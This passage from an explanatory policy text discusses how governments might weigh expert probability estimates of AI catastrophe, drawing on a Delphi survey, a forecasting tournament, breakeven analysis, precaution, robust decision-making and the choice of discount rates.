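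Lohn therefore recommends that officials who ask experts for the probability of a catastrophe also ask how strong the evidence is for and against it happening. One expert might say 25 percent because they know a great deal and a quarter of the evidence points to catastrophe, while another might give the same figure knowing almost nothing. These questions are easy to ask, but Lohn accepts that the answers are still subjective, and they are also hard to combine. Suppose two experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of catastrophe. Their combined certainty is 32 percent if the rest of each answer is ignorance, but only 3 or 4 percent if the rest is evidence against catastrophe.

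### What 272 experts estimated

The most detailed attempt to put present and possible AI harms on one scale is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, then answer again. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed every round.

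The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems pursuing their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
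|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | Global democratic collapse |

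Experts did this for two scenarios. "Business as usual" meant no additional AI-specific safeguards, and "pragmatic mitigations" meant that organizations and governments made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These were the five most severe risks under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
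| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Centralized power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, five still exceeded 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, centralized power, environmental harm (12 percent), and inequality and unemployment (11 percent). All 24 stayed at or above 5 percent. Mean severity fell for every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points.

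These alarming figures don't imply that a million people will probably die, because a $100 billion loss with no deaths also counts as catastrophic, as does a worldwide collapse of privacy. The scale doesn't make clear whether the $100 billion must come from one event or can build up over the period, and one expert who commented on discrimination thought in yearly totals. Fraud that cost the world $21 billion a year for five years could therefore fall in the same category as a pandemic. The 24 percentages also can't be added together, because one event could count under several risks.

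The percentages are also averages across the panel, and a few very worried experts can raise an average a lot. If nine experts say 1 percent and a tenth says 90 percent, the mean is 9.9 percent but the median is 1 percent. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, warns that means are misleading when estimates span several orders of magnitude. The choice of average can matter even when estimates are closer together. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, combined estimates of 10, 2 and 0.8 percent for one kind of biological or chemical accident using a geometric mean and reported 2.6 percent, while the ordinary mean is 4.3 percent. The ordinary mean is still a sensible input for expected loss if each expert is equally likely to be right, but a planner should see the median beside it. The intervals in the table show how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts, but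 not how wrong such experts might be as a group.

The panel may have been more worried than experts in general. Only 20 percent of the people whose invitations the researchers could track completed the survey, some others nominated themselves, and everyone rated their own specialties. Another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Knowing the research may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to read it.

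A government should be especially careful with the mitigation column. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the scenario brief and accept that experts may have imagined quite different policies, so the fall from 21 to 12 percent for weapons and cyberattacks is not an estimate of what any particular law would achieve. The study also didn't ask which mitigations would work or what they would cost.

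Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues ranked overreliance on AI 20th in severity, but eighth when they chose the three risks that concerned them most. Only experts in a subject rated its severity, while all 272 could choose any risk as a concern. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's own specialties may have come to mind more easily, or that experts cared about harms the severity scale did not fully capture. The second explanation seems likely for overreliance, which includes emotional dependence, weaker social ties and loss of autonomy, because none of the scale's ten kinds of harm directly measures loneliness or dependence. Millions of people could become unhealthily attached to chatbots without it showing up as deaths, lost money or voter suppression. A ministry that ranked risks only by their severity scores would neglect this harm.

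### A tournament with much lower estimates

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced far lower numbers. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various threats make forecasts and try to persuade each other. A catastrophe meant that more than 10 percent of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people survived. Hadshar gives these medians for AI:

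| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The Delphi panel's estimate of 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the AI experts' estimate for 2030 and more than 2,000 times the superforecasters'. Much of the gap comes from different definitions, since the tournament's threshold is about 800 million deaths and the Delphi panel's is 1 million.

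Nobody knows how much rarer the larger disaster is, but suppose that each tenfold increase in deaths makes a disaster three times rarer. Going from 1 million to 800 million deaths is about 2.9 tenfold steps, so the probability falls by a factor of 3^2.9, or about 24, from 21.5 percent to 0.9 percent. If each step makes the disaster five times rarer, the probability falls to 0.2 percent. The estimate from the tournament's AI experts is between these two results, so the different definitions alone could explain why it differs from the Delphi panel's. Reaching the superforecasters' 0.01 percent would require each step to make the disaster about 14 times rarer.

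Other differences also affect the comparison. The Delphi definition also includes losses of money and freedom, and its figures are means instead of medians. The tournament took place about three years earlier, before much of the recent progress in AI. But it asked about AI catastrophes of every kind, which should have made its figures higher than the Delphi panel's figure for any single risk.

Both groups in the tournament answered the same question, so definitions can't explain why the AI experts' estimate for 2030 was 35 times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, barely changed either group's views. They suspect that participants looked for evidence confirming what they already thought, since nobody would find out for decades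 who was right.

In *What did forecasters get right and wrong …?*, the Forecasting Research Institute examined 38 of the short-term questions that had answers by 2025. As in Todd's comparison, both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. For example, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 percent. But across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk. These results are grounds for distrusting the superforecasters' low risk estimates somewhat, but they don't justify adopting the experts' high ones.

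The two groups disagreed less about priorities than about probabilities. When the organizers asked where an extra $10,000 or 100 more researchers should go, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe but apparently considered AI more neglected.

A better comparison would use the same respondents for both definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a newer survey of experts, superforecasters and the public about catastrophes that kill over 10 percent of humanity, smaller AI disasters and losses from cybercrime.

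### Should governments use these probabilities at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of extinction risk from AI. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by stopping companies from releasing open models, owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept. Insurers can base their estimates on records of past accidents, and astronomers can use physics to estimate asteroid risk. There are no comparable past events and no reliable theory for extinction caused by AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard the estimates as intuitions expressed as numbers.

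A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that their estimates for rare disasters are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability, and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1 percent. Telling them apart would take about 100 million forecasts with the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, and about a trillion with another, the Brier score. Someone could therefore overestimate rare disasters a thousandfold and still have an excellent record. Underestimating them is riskier for a forecaster's record, because under the logarithmic score a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens can never recover.

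Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that these probability estimates lead to extreme policies. If extinction counts as an almost infinite loss, even a tiny probability makes preventing it everyone's top priority, much as Pascal argued that any chance of eternal hell is a reason to believe in God. They think governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They do think forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects can be useful.

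A reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either, and that governments should also want policies that help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor leave possible underestimates out of their argument because, they say, people who want to restrict freedom have to prove their case. That is a defensible political principle, but it doesn't affect how large the risk is.

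Defenders of forecasting add that officials who call a risk "negligible" are still estimating its probability. The word is vaguer than a number because people interpret it differently. Stating a probability also lets others see what would change the forecaster's mind. If an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down a national grid for a day, someone who had thought this nearly impossible should become much more worried, while someone who had expected it would hardly change their estimate.

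Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no government should treat 3 percent as a measurement, and that a survey average alone is a poor justification for an expensive law. Their advice to prefer superforecasters over AI experts looks weaker than it did in 2024, because superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress. But a government must decide whether to act while the experts disagree, and either choice implies some view of the risk.

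### Expected loss and breakeven analysis

A hypothetical country with 80 million people, 1 percent of the world's population, has $1 billion to spend by 2030. A fraud program would prevent $1.5 billion in losses. Officials guess that security and testing rules for AI companies would remove a tenth of the risk of an AI catastrophe like the one in the tournament. Such a catastrophe would kill 8 million of the country's people, a loss of $8 trillion if officials value each life at $1 million.

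At the AI experts' probability of 0.35 percent, the expected loss is $28 billion and the rules prevent $2.8 billion of it, so they rank above the fraud program. At the superforecasters' 0.01 percent, the rules prevent only $80 million and rank far below it. Expected loss works well when people agree on the probability, but here people who disagree about the probability will also disagree about how much money the rules save.

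*Breakeven analysis* calculates how likely the catastrophe must be for the measure to be worthwhile. Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, include it among the methods for assessing AI rules when standard cost-benefit analysis doesn't work. If *B* is the benefit of the best alternative use of the money, *r* the share of the risk that the measure removes, and *L* the loss, the breakeven probability is *B* ÷ (*r* × *L*). In this example, it is $1.5 billion ÷ (0.1 × $8 trillion) = 0.19 percent. Officials then need to agree only on whether the chance is above or below 0.19 percent.

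The answer depends heavily on which losses the government counts:

| Loss the government counts | Size | Breakeven probability |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest financial catastrophe in the Delphi study | $100 billion | 15% |
| 8 million deaths in this country | $8 trillion | 0.19% |
| 800 million deaths worldwide | $800 trillion | 0.0019% |

A common mistake is to combine a probability from one definition with a loss from another, such as multiplying the Delphi panel's 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks by 800 million deaths. The 21 percent should be compared with the breakeven point in the top row, which it exceeds. Even that comparison favors the rules, because the panel was estimating harm anywhere in the world. The tournament's figures should be compared with the other two rows. If the government counts deaths abroad, even the superforecasters' 0.01 percent is high enough to justify the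 rules.

The least reliable figure in this calculation is probably the tenth of the risk that the rules are assumed to remove. If they removed only 1 percent, every breakeven probability would be ten times higher. The top row would then need a probability of 150 percent, which is impossible, so the fraud program would be the better choice however likely officials thought the catastrophe was. Asking for evidence that a measure works also helps guard against arguments like Pascal's, since a huge possible loss doesn't justify a rule that would do nothing to prevent it.

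### Precaution

The *precautionary principle* is the idea that a government may act against a serious danger before scientists have proved it. There are more than 20 definitions. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, compares three, which ask very different things of a regulator:

- The weak version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, applies to threats of serious or irreversible damage. A lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures.
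- The strong version, from a 1998 conference at Wingspread in Wisconsin, applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment. It doesn't mention costs, and the people who want to go ahead have the burden of proof.
- The super-strong version blocks an activity that poses a risk of significant damage until scientific evidence shows the damage will not happen.

Some industry groups and think tanks have proposed an *innovation principle* in response. Under a mild form, regulators would assess how a rule would affect innovation. Under the strongest form, innovation could proceed unless someone makes a compelling case that it will cause serious harm.

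The super-strong version of the precautionary principle is a poor guide to AI. Nobody can prove that a general-purpose model will never contribute to a disaster, so the principle would forbid almost every model, including those that help banks detect fraud. The strongest innovation principle would permit too much, because it requires compelling proof of a risk before regulators can act, and compelling proof of a pandemic risk might not exist until the pandemic has started.

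Kaivanto argues that the mild forms are compatible, because both require regulators to count the cost of stopping something safe and the cost of allowing something dangerous. Suppose delaying a new model would cost $10 billion if the model is safe, and releasing it would cost $1 trillion if it is dangerous. If the chance of danger is 2 percent, the expected cost of delaying is 0.98 × $10 billion = $9.8 billion and the expected cost of releasing is 0.02 × $1 trillion = $20 billion, so the regulator should delay. If the chance is 0.5 percent, the expected costs are about $10 billion and $5 billion, so the regulator should allow the release.

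So even the sensible version of precaution needs a rough probability, but it adds the rule that officials can't reject protection against a catastrophe merely because the evidence for the catastrophe is weaker than the evidence on fraud. Gibson and Tang conclude that policymakers should err on the side of caution because the harm could be so large, while staying ready to revise rules as evidence arrives.

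### Measures that do well across many scenarios

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the research organization RAND developed *robust decision-making* to avoid relying on one set of probabilities. Analysts list possible measures and a wide range of futures, then calculate how each measure performs in each future. They look for the conditions under which a promising measure fails, revise the measure, and test it again. They can compare measures by *regret*, the difference between what a measure achieves in a given future and what the best option would have achieved there.

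This invented example gives net benefits in billions of dollars:

| Measure | Negligible catastrophe risk | Moderate risk | High risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank call-back rule | 3 | 3 | 3 | 37 |
| Security and testing rules for AI companies | 1 | 5 | 25 | 15 |
| Licenses that restrict AI development | −6 | 4 | 40 | 9 |

Narayanan and Kapoor's advice would exclude the licenses, which do harm if the risk is negligible. A planner who wants to minimize the largest regret would choose the licenses, because they avoid the biggest missed opportunity. Security and testing rules do some good in every column, so they are the natural compromise if officials can't agree.

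The method still requires some probability judgments. If the planner leaves out the high-risk column as too far-fetched, the largest regrets become 2, 2 and 9, and the licenses drop from the best option to the worst. Choosing which futures to include is a judgment about what is likely, so the planner should invite people who disagree to add columns of their own.

The futures also need to include how companies react to regulation. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that companies often redesign or relabel their systems to avoid a strictly regulated category, which moves the harm elsewhere instead of removing it. Paz recommends simulating such reactions before passing a rule. In the example, the planner could add a future in which half the developers move abroad and see how much of the licenses' $40 billion remains.

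### How a risk matrix can misrank risks

Many governments would instead use a risk matrix, a grid that rates risks by likelihood and impact. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such a grid can rank a smaller risk above a much larger one.

The Delphi study's "severe" level runs from about 100 deaths to 1 million. Suppose a ministry combines it with two likelihood bands, "unlikely" (below 10 percent) and "possible" (10 to 40 percent). Risk A has a 30 percent chance of killing 200 people. Risk B has a 9 percent chance of killing 900,000.

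| | Likelihood | Impact | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | Possible | Severe | 60 |
| Risk B | Unlikely | Severe | 81,000 |

The matrix ranks A above B because both fall in the "severe" band and A is more likely, although B's expected deaths are 1,350 times greater. Narrower bands would reduce the problem but not eliminate it, since any band treats different numbers as the same. Cox found that matrices can do worse than random choice when more frequent risks are less severe. AI risks largely follow that pattern, since fraud happens every day but is far less severe than a possible takeover.

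Averaging severity scores causes a similar problem. The Delphi study scores severity from 1 to 5, but the harm represented grows roughly a hundredfold or more with each level. A risk certain to cause a $1 billion loss scores 4. A risk with a 60 percent chance of a $50 million loss and a 40 percent chance of a $100 billion loss scores (0.6 × 3) + (0.4 × 5) = 3.8, although its expected loss is about 40 times larger. A similar effect may have influenced the study's own ranking. The panel gave AI systems that pursue their own goals about a 17 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 12.8 percent for false information, yet of the two, only false information made the top five by mean severity.

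A ministry can keep the matrix to start a discussion, as long as it writes the low and high estimates of expected harm beside each risk. Officials would then see that A and B don't belong next to each other.

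## Discounting later harms

The earlier examples count a billion dollars lost in ten years the same as a billion lost next year. Government economists usually *discount* the later loss, meaning they count it for less because it comes later. The *discount rate* is how much less it counts for each year of delay. At a high enough rate, a catastrophe that would kill millions of people a century from now can count for less in a budget than this year's losses from fraud.

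### Present value

The *present value* (PV) of a future harm is the amount it counts for today:

PV = H ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here *H* is the size of the harm, *r* is the discount rate and *t* is the number of years until the harm happens. At 3 percent, a harm of 100 in five years has a present value of 100 ÷ 1.03^5, or about 86. The rates in this section exclude inflation, so *H* is in today's prices.

| A harm of 100 that comes in | At 7% | At 3% | At 2% |
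|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 71 | 86 | 91 |
| 10 years | 51 | 74 | 82 |
| 30 years | 13 | 41 | 55 |
| 100 years | 0.1 | 5 | 14 |

The choice of discount rate has little effect on priorities among risks due within a decade. Lowering the rate from 7 to 2 percent makes a harm ten years away count 1.6 times as much. Probability estimates can differ by much more, and the AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 35 times the superforecasters' figure. Over a century, the same change of rate makes a harm count about 120 times as much, which can easily reverse a decision. In an example from an article by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, spending $10 trillion today would prevent $100 trillion of climate damage in 100 years. Preventing that damage is worth about $14 trillion today at a 2 percent rate, which is more than the amount spent,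 but only about $5 trillion at 3 percent.

When the date of a harm is uncertain, a planner can apply the formula to each possible date and weight the results by their probabilities. Suppose a $50 billion loss has a 10 percent chance of occurring in year 5, a 10 percent chance in year 50, and an 80 percent chance of never occurring. At 3 percent, its present value is (0.1 × $43 billion) + (0.1 × $11 billion), or about $5.5 billion. This calculation already includes the 80 percent chance of no loss, so raising the discount rate because the harm is speculative would count the same doubt twice.

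### Four reasons to discount

Many governments and economists build a rate from the Ramsey formula, which economists derived from a 1928 paper on saving by the British mathematician Frank Ramsey. In the version Britain has used, it is:

r = ρ + μg + L

- *ρ* is impatience, the amount by which people's well-being counts for less each year simply because it comes later.
- *g* is the yearly growth in what the average person consumes.
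- *μ* is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If *μ* is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich.
- *L* is an allowance for catastrophes and other events that could wipe out a project's benefits.

Until this autumn, Britain set *ρ* at 0.5 percent, *μ* at 1, *g* at 2 percent and *L* at 1 percent, which gave a discount rate of 0.5 + (1 × 2) + 1 = 3.5 percent. The three terms in that sum reflect three reasons to discount, which are impatience, the greater wealth of future people, and the chance that nobody will be there to benefit. Economists who prefer a fourth reason, the return on capital, take the rate from financial markets instead. All four reasons apply reasonably well to lost money, but they apply differently to deaths and to extinction.

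If people keep getting richer, losing $1,000 to fraud will hurt them less in 2060 than it does now, but their deaths will be just as bad. Britain has therefore left the growth term out of its discount rate for health, which lowers the rate from 3.5 to 1.5 percent. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, a study for the British Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) would rather discount everything at the same rate and let the money value of health rise over time, since richer people pay more to stay alive. If that value rises by 2 percent a year, the two methods give almost the same answer. Fixing the value of a life at $10 million forever and discounting it at the full rate wrongly treats deaths in 2060 as less important because the victims will be richer. The same correction applies to deaths from extinction.

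The return on capital matters because a government could invest its money instead of preventing a harm. At 3 percent, $1 billion grows to $1.34 billion in ten years, which may be enough to compensate fraud victims with some left over. Money can't compensate the dead, although a larger fund might save more lives later, for instance by paying for more vaccine factories. The fund is useless against extinction unless the government spends it on protection beforehand. The argument is also weak over very long periods, because no investment is safe for centuries.

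In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a discussion among health economists, Matthew Taylor illustrates impatience with children counting down to a birthday and adults putting off the dentist. Hayden Holmes points out that nobody can save health for later, and that many people would accept slightly worse health now to be healthier in old age. Someone's impatience about their own life is also a poor guide to how much a stranger's death should count. Whether such impatience should reduce the weight given to other people's later deaths is the main ethical dispute about discounting, for ordinary deaths as well as for extinction.

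The chance that nobody will be alive to benefit is a good reason to discount every kind of future benefit, including preventing extinction. Protecting people from AI in 2100 achieves nothing if a nuclear war has already killed them. The rate should be small, though. Britain's 1 percent for *L* combined extinction risk with individual deaths and projects becoming obsolete, in unspecified proportions. If it were all extinction risk, humanity would have a 63 percent chance of dying out within a century. A planner must also leave out the risk that the measure itself would remove. Otherwise, a safeguard against AI would appear less valuable the more dangerous AI was.

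Freeman and Groom think standard discounting is unsuitable for extinction and other irreversible outcomes. They recommend real options methods, which, separately from discounting, put a value on keeping choices open while waiting for information.

### The rates governments use

American regulators take their discount rates from Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on analyzing proposed rules. The office originally recommended 10 percent and cut this to 7 percent in 1992 (Cordes 2026, *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*). In 2003 the office told agencies to show results at both 3 and 7 percent. The 3 percent rate was the average return on ten-year government bonds over the previous three decades, and the 7 percent rate approximated the return on private capital. Agencies could also test a lower rate for rules that affect later generations.

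The Biden administration replaced both rates in November 2023 with a default of 2 percent and a schedule of lower rates for the distant future. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie 2025), officials started with the average bond return from 1993 to 2022, which was 1.7 percent after consumer price inflation, and added 0.3 points because they preferred a different price index. Cordes, who reviewed the draft for the budget office, thought 1.7 percent was falsely precise and probably too low, since central banks had deliberately held interest rates down for part of that period. Cordes suggested 3 percent, with 2 percent and 4 or 5 percent as alternatives, and found little justification for the draft's particular schedule of declining rates. Early in 2025 the Trump administration withdrew the new circular and restored the 2003 version.

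Suppose a rule costs $400 million now and prevents $1 billion of harm in 30 years. Preventing that harm is worth $552 million today at a discount rate of 2 percent, $412 million at 3 percent and $131 million at 7 percent. The rule would have passed comfortably in 2024, when the rate was 2 percent. Since the change, it barely passes the required test at 3 percent and clearly fails the one at 7 percent. If the harm were five years away, the rule would pass at all three rates.

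Britain, by contrast, is cutting the single discount rate that its Treasury sets in the *Green Book*, the manual for judging public projects and regulations. The government announced in September 2026 that it would cut the main rate from 3.5 to 3 percent. According to the University of York (2026), it confirmed the cut in the autumn Budget and promised to review the rate every five years. It accepted 15 of Freeman and Groom's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part.

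Freeman and Groom lowered expected growth to 1.5 percent and raised *μ* to 1.25. They subtracted half a percentage point because the possibility of rare economic disasters makes it worth saving more. This gives 0.5 + (1.25 × 1.5) − 0.5 = 1.875 percent. After comparing this with bond yields, a survey and other countries' practice, they rounded it to 2 percent. They then added 1 percentage point for risk, because most public projects pay off best when the economy is already doing well. This addition replaces the old allowance for catastrophe.

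Their exception for "social insurance" matters most for AI. A pandemic preparedness program does little in ordinary years and a great deal in terrible ones, when people are poorer and need help most. Freeman and Groom recommend a lower rate for such projects, subject to the Treasury's consent in each case:

| Years from now | Standard projects | Social insurance |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3% | 1.5% |
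| 31–75 | 2.5% | 1% |
| 76–125 | 2.25% | 0.75% |
| Beyond 125 | Separate analysis | Separate analysis |

Each rate applies only to the years in its row, so a standard benefit in year 50 is discounted at 3 percent for 30 years and at 2.5 percent for 20. A safeguard against AI-assisted pandemics would be a strong candidate for the lower rate. If it prevented £100 million of harm 20 years from now, that benefit would be valued at £74 million today instead of £55 million. A bank call-back rule probably wouldn't qualify, because it saves about as much in good years as in bad ones.

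The exception also corrects an odd result of the Ramsey formula. If AI raised growth to 10 percent a year, the formula with *ρ* at 0.5 percent and *μ* at 1.25 would give a discount rate of 13 percent, and a harm 30 years away would hardly count. But a safeguard against an AI catastrophe is worth most in futures where the boom ends in disaster, so the growth rate from futures without a disaster is the wrong one to use.

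Changing the discount rate changes only how a government values future sums. Days after Britain announced its cut, an opposition member of parliament asked how it would affect the cost of the 99-year treaty with Mauritius over the Chagos Islands. The minister replied that the payments were still £101 million a year in today's money and that only their present value had changed (UK Parliament, *Chagos Islands*, 2026). Ninety-nine such payments are worth about £2.8 billion at a constant rate of 3.5 percent and £3.2 billion at 3 percent.

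### When the right rate is uncertain

Nobody knows what capital will earn, or how fast people will get richer, over the next century. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, showed that economists should handle this uncertainty by averaging the present values under each possible discount rate, rather than averaging the rates.

Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 7 percent, and will stay there permanently. The average rate is 4 percent. The *effective rate*, *R*, is the single rate that gives the same result as averaging the two present values:

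1 ÷ (1 + R)^t = ½ × 1 ÷ 1.01^t + ½ × 1 ÷ 1.07^t

A harm of 100 in ten years has a present value of 90.5 at an annual discount rate of 1 percent and 50.8 at 7 percent. The average of these present values is 70.7, which corresponds to an annual discount rate of 3.5 percent.

| Years until the harm | Value at 1% | Value at 7% | Average | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.5 | 50.8 | 70.7 | 3.5% |
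| 30 | 74.2 | 13.1 | 43.7 | 2.8% |
| 100 | 37.0 | 0.1 | 18.5 | 1.7% |
| 200 | 13.7 | 0.0001 | 6.8 | 1.4% |

The effective rate falls because compounding at 7 percent reduces the present value of distant harms to almost nothing. After a century, nearly all of the average comes from the 1 percent case, and over longer periods the effective rate approaches 1 percent. Discounting at 4 percent would give the harm in 100 years a value of 2 instead of 18.5.

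Christian Gollier, of the Toulouse School of Economics, pointed out that Weitzman's averaging could equally well be applied to what today's money would grow to. In 100 years, $1 becomes $2.70 at 1 percent and $868 at 7 percent, which averages about $435. That is equivalent to a rate of 6.3 percent, which rises towards 7 percent over longer periods. If a government can spend $1 now to prevent $100 of harm in a century, Weitzman's method values the benefit at $18.50 and favors spending. Gollier's method favors investing the dollar instead, because it would grow to $435 on average, more than the $100 of harm prevented. Economists call this contradiction the *Weitzman–Gollier puzzle*.

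Gollier and Weitzman (2009), in *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, resolved the conflict between the two original methods, both of which ignored how much an extra dollar is worth in each possible future. If capital earns 7 percent for a century, people end up about 320 times richer than if it earns 1 percent. When *μ* is 1, an extra dollar is then worth about 1/320 as much to them. The table applies this weight to the choice between preventing the harm and investing the dollar.

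| | If capital earns 1% | If capital earns 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | $100 | $100 |
| What the dollar would have earned | $2.70 | $868 |
| Gain from preventing the harm | $97.30 | −$768 |
| Gain after weighting | $97.30 | −$2.40 |

Preventing the harm now is the better choice under either method. With these weights, the two methods give the same effective rate, which declines towards the lowest possible rate. When *μ* is 1, Weitzman's original formula is exactly right. For other values of *μ*, the probabilities need adjusting, but the rate still declines.

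The proof holds only if the uncertainty persists. If interest rates fluctuate around a known average, high and low periods largely cancel out and the effective rate falls much less. Freeman and Groom examined British consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary fluctuations were too brief and too small to justify a steep decline. Only the possibility of long periods of slower growth justified one, and they estimated a fall of 0.75 percentage points over 100 years. That is far more gradual than the fall in the invented example, where the two possible rates were six points apart.

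### How much would it be worth spending?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, combines discounting with the value people place on their own lives. Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of national income to limit a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 percent. Jones accepts that 4 percent may not have been the right amount, but uses the comparison to argue that large sums are not absurd when everyone's life is at risk.

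In the model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction, which either happens at the end of a period of about ten years or doesn't happen at all. They should keep spending until the next dollar of consumption is worth the same to them as the next dollar of safety. At that point:

s ÷ (1 − s) = e × p × v

The left side is the share of income spent on safety, *s*, divided by the share consumed. On the right are three terms:

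- *e* is the effectiveness of spending. Jones thinks it plausible that spending 1 percent more would reduce the risk by at least 0.01 percent of its current level, so *e* is 0.01.
- *p* is the risk, which Jones sets at 1 percent. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers the median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question.
- *v* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so *v* is about 180.

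Multiplying the three values gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, or 1.8 percent of national income a year. This figure does not include future generations.

The full model replaces the fixed 0.01 with a curve on which each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. In the baseline case half of the 1 percent risk is removable, and spending a whole year's national income would remove half of that half. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of income every year for ten years, or about $13,400 per American per year. This cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

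| Change from the baseline | Best share of income |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's income removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Spending nothing can also be best. Jones gives a rough test, which multiplies the share of the removable risk that a year's income would eliminate, the number of years available, and the expected value of the lives lost to the removable risk, measured in years of income. If the product is below 1, even the first dollar is better spent on consumption. In the baseline, the share is 0.5, there are 10 years available, and the expected loss is about 0.6 years of income (half of a 1 percent risk to a life worth 120 years of income, after discounting and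 ten years of aging), so the product is 3. It falls to 0.6 if spending is five times less effective or if only a tenth of the risk is removable, and to 0.3 if the risk is 0.1 percent.

By this test, discounting matters much less than the size of the risk. Raising Jones's discount rate from 1 to 7 percent a year lowers the product from 3 to about 1.7, so some spending is still worthwhile. But if the risk is below about a third of 1 percent, spending nothing is best even at Jones's lower rate. The superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38 percent chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, spread evenly, is about 0.05 percent a decade, far below the threshold. The AI experts' estimate of 3 percent comes to just under 0.4 percent a decade, slightly above it.

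Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk evenly from 0 to 2 percent and varying the other assumptions widely. The best share averaged 8.1 percent of income. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent. These figures depend on the ranges Jones chose, and someone who shared the superforecasters' view would draw nearly all the risks from near the bottom of the 0 to 2 percent range.

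The effectiveness figures are the weakest part of the model, because nobody has measured how much of the risk any amount of money would remove. A government also could not quickly spend 15.8 percent of national income effectively on safety, when a unit of 36 people is struggling to hire. Still, Jones makes a persuasive case that a 1 percent risk would justify spending far more than the $10 million a year that the American testing center receives. But the model calculates total spending for only one risk, so it doesn't help a ministry divide a fixed sum among several.

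### Do future generations count equally?

The disagreement about impatience is partly about how a yearly discount that makes little difference over a few years compounds over longer periods. If well-being loses 1.5 percent of its weight each year, a person living 50 years from now counts for about half as much as someone alive today, and a person living in 300 years counts for about 1 percent as much. At 0.5 percent a year, they count for nearly 80 percent and just over 20 percent as much, respectively.

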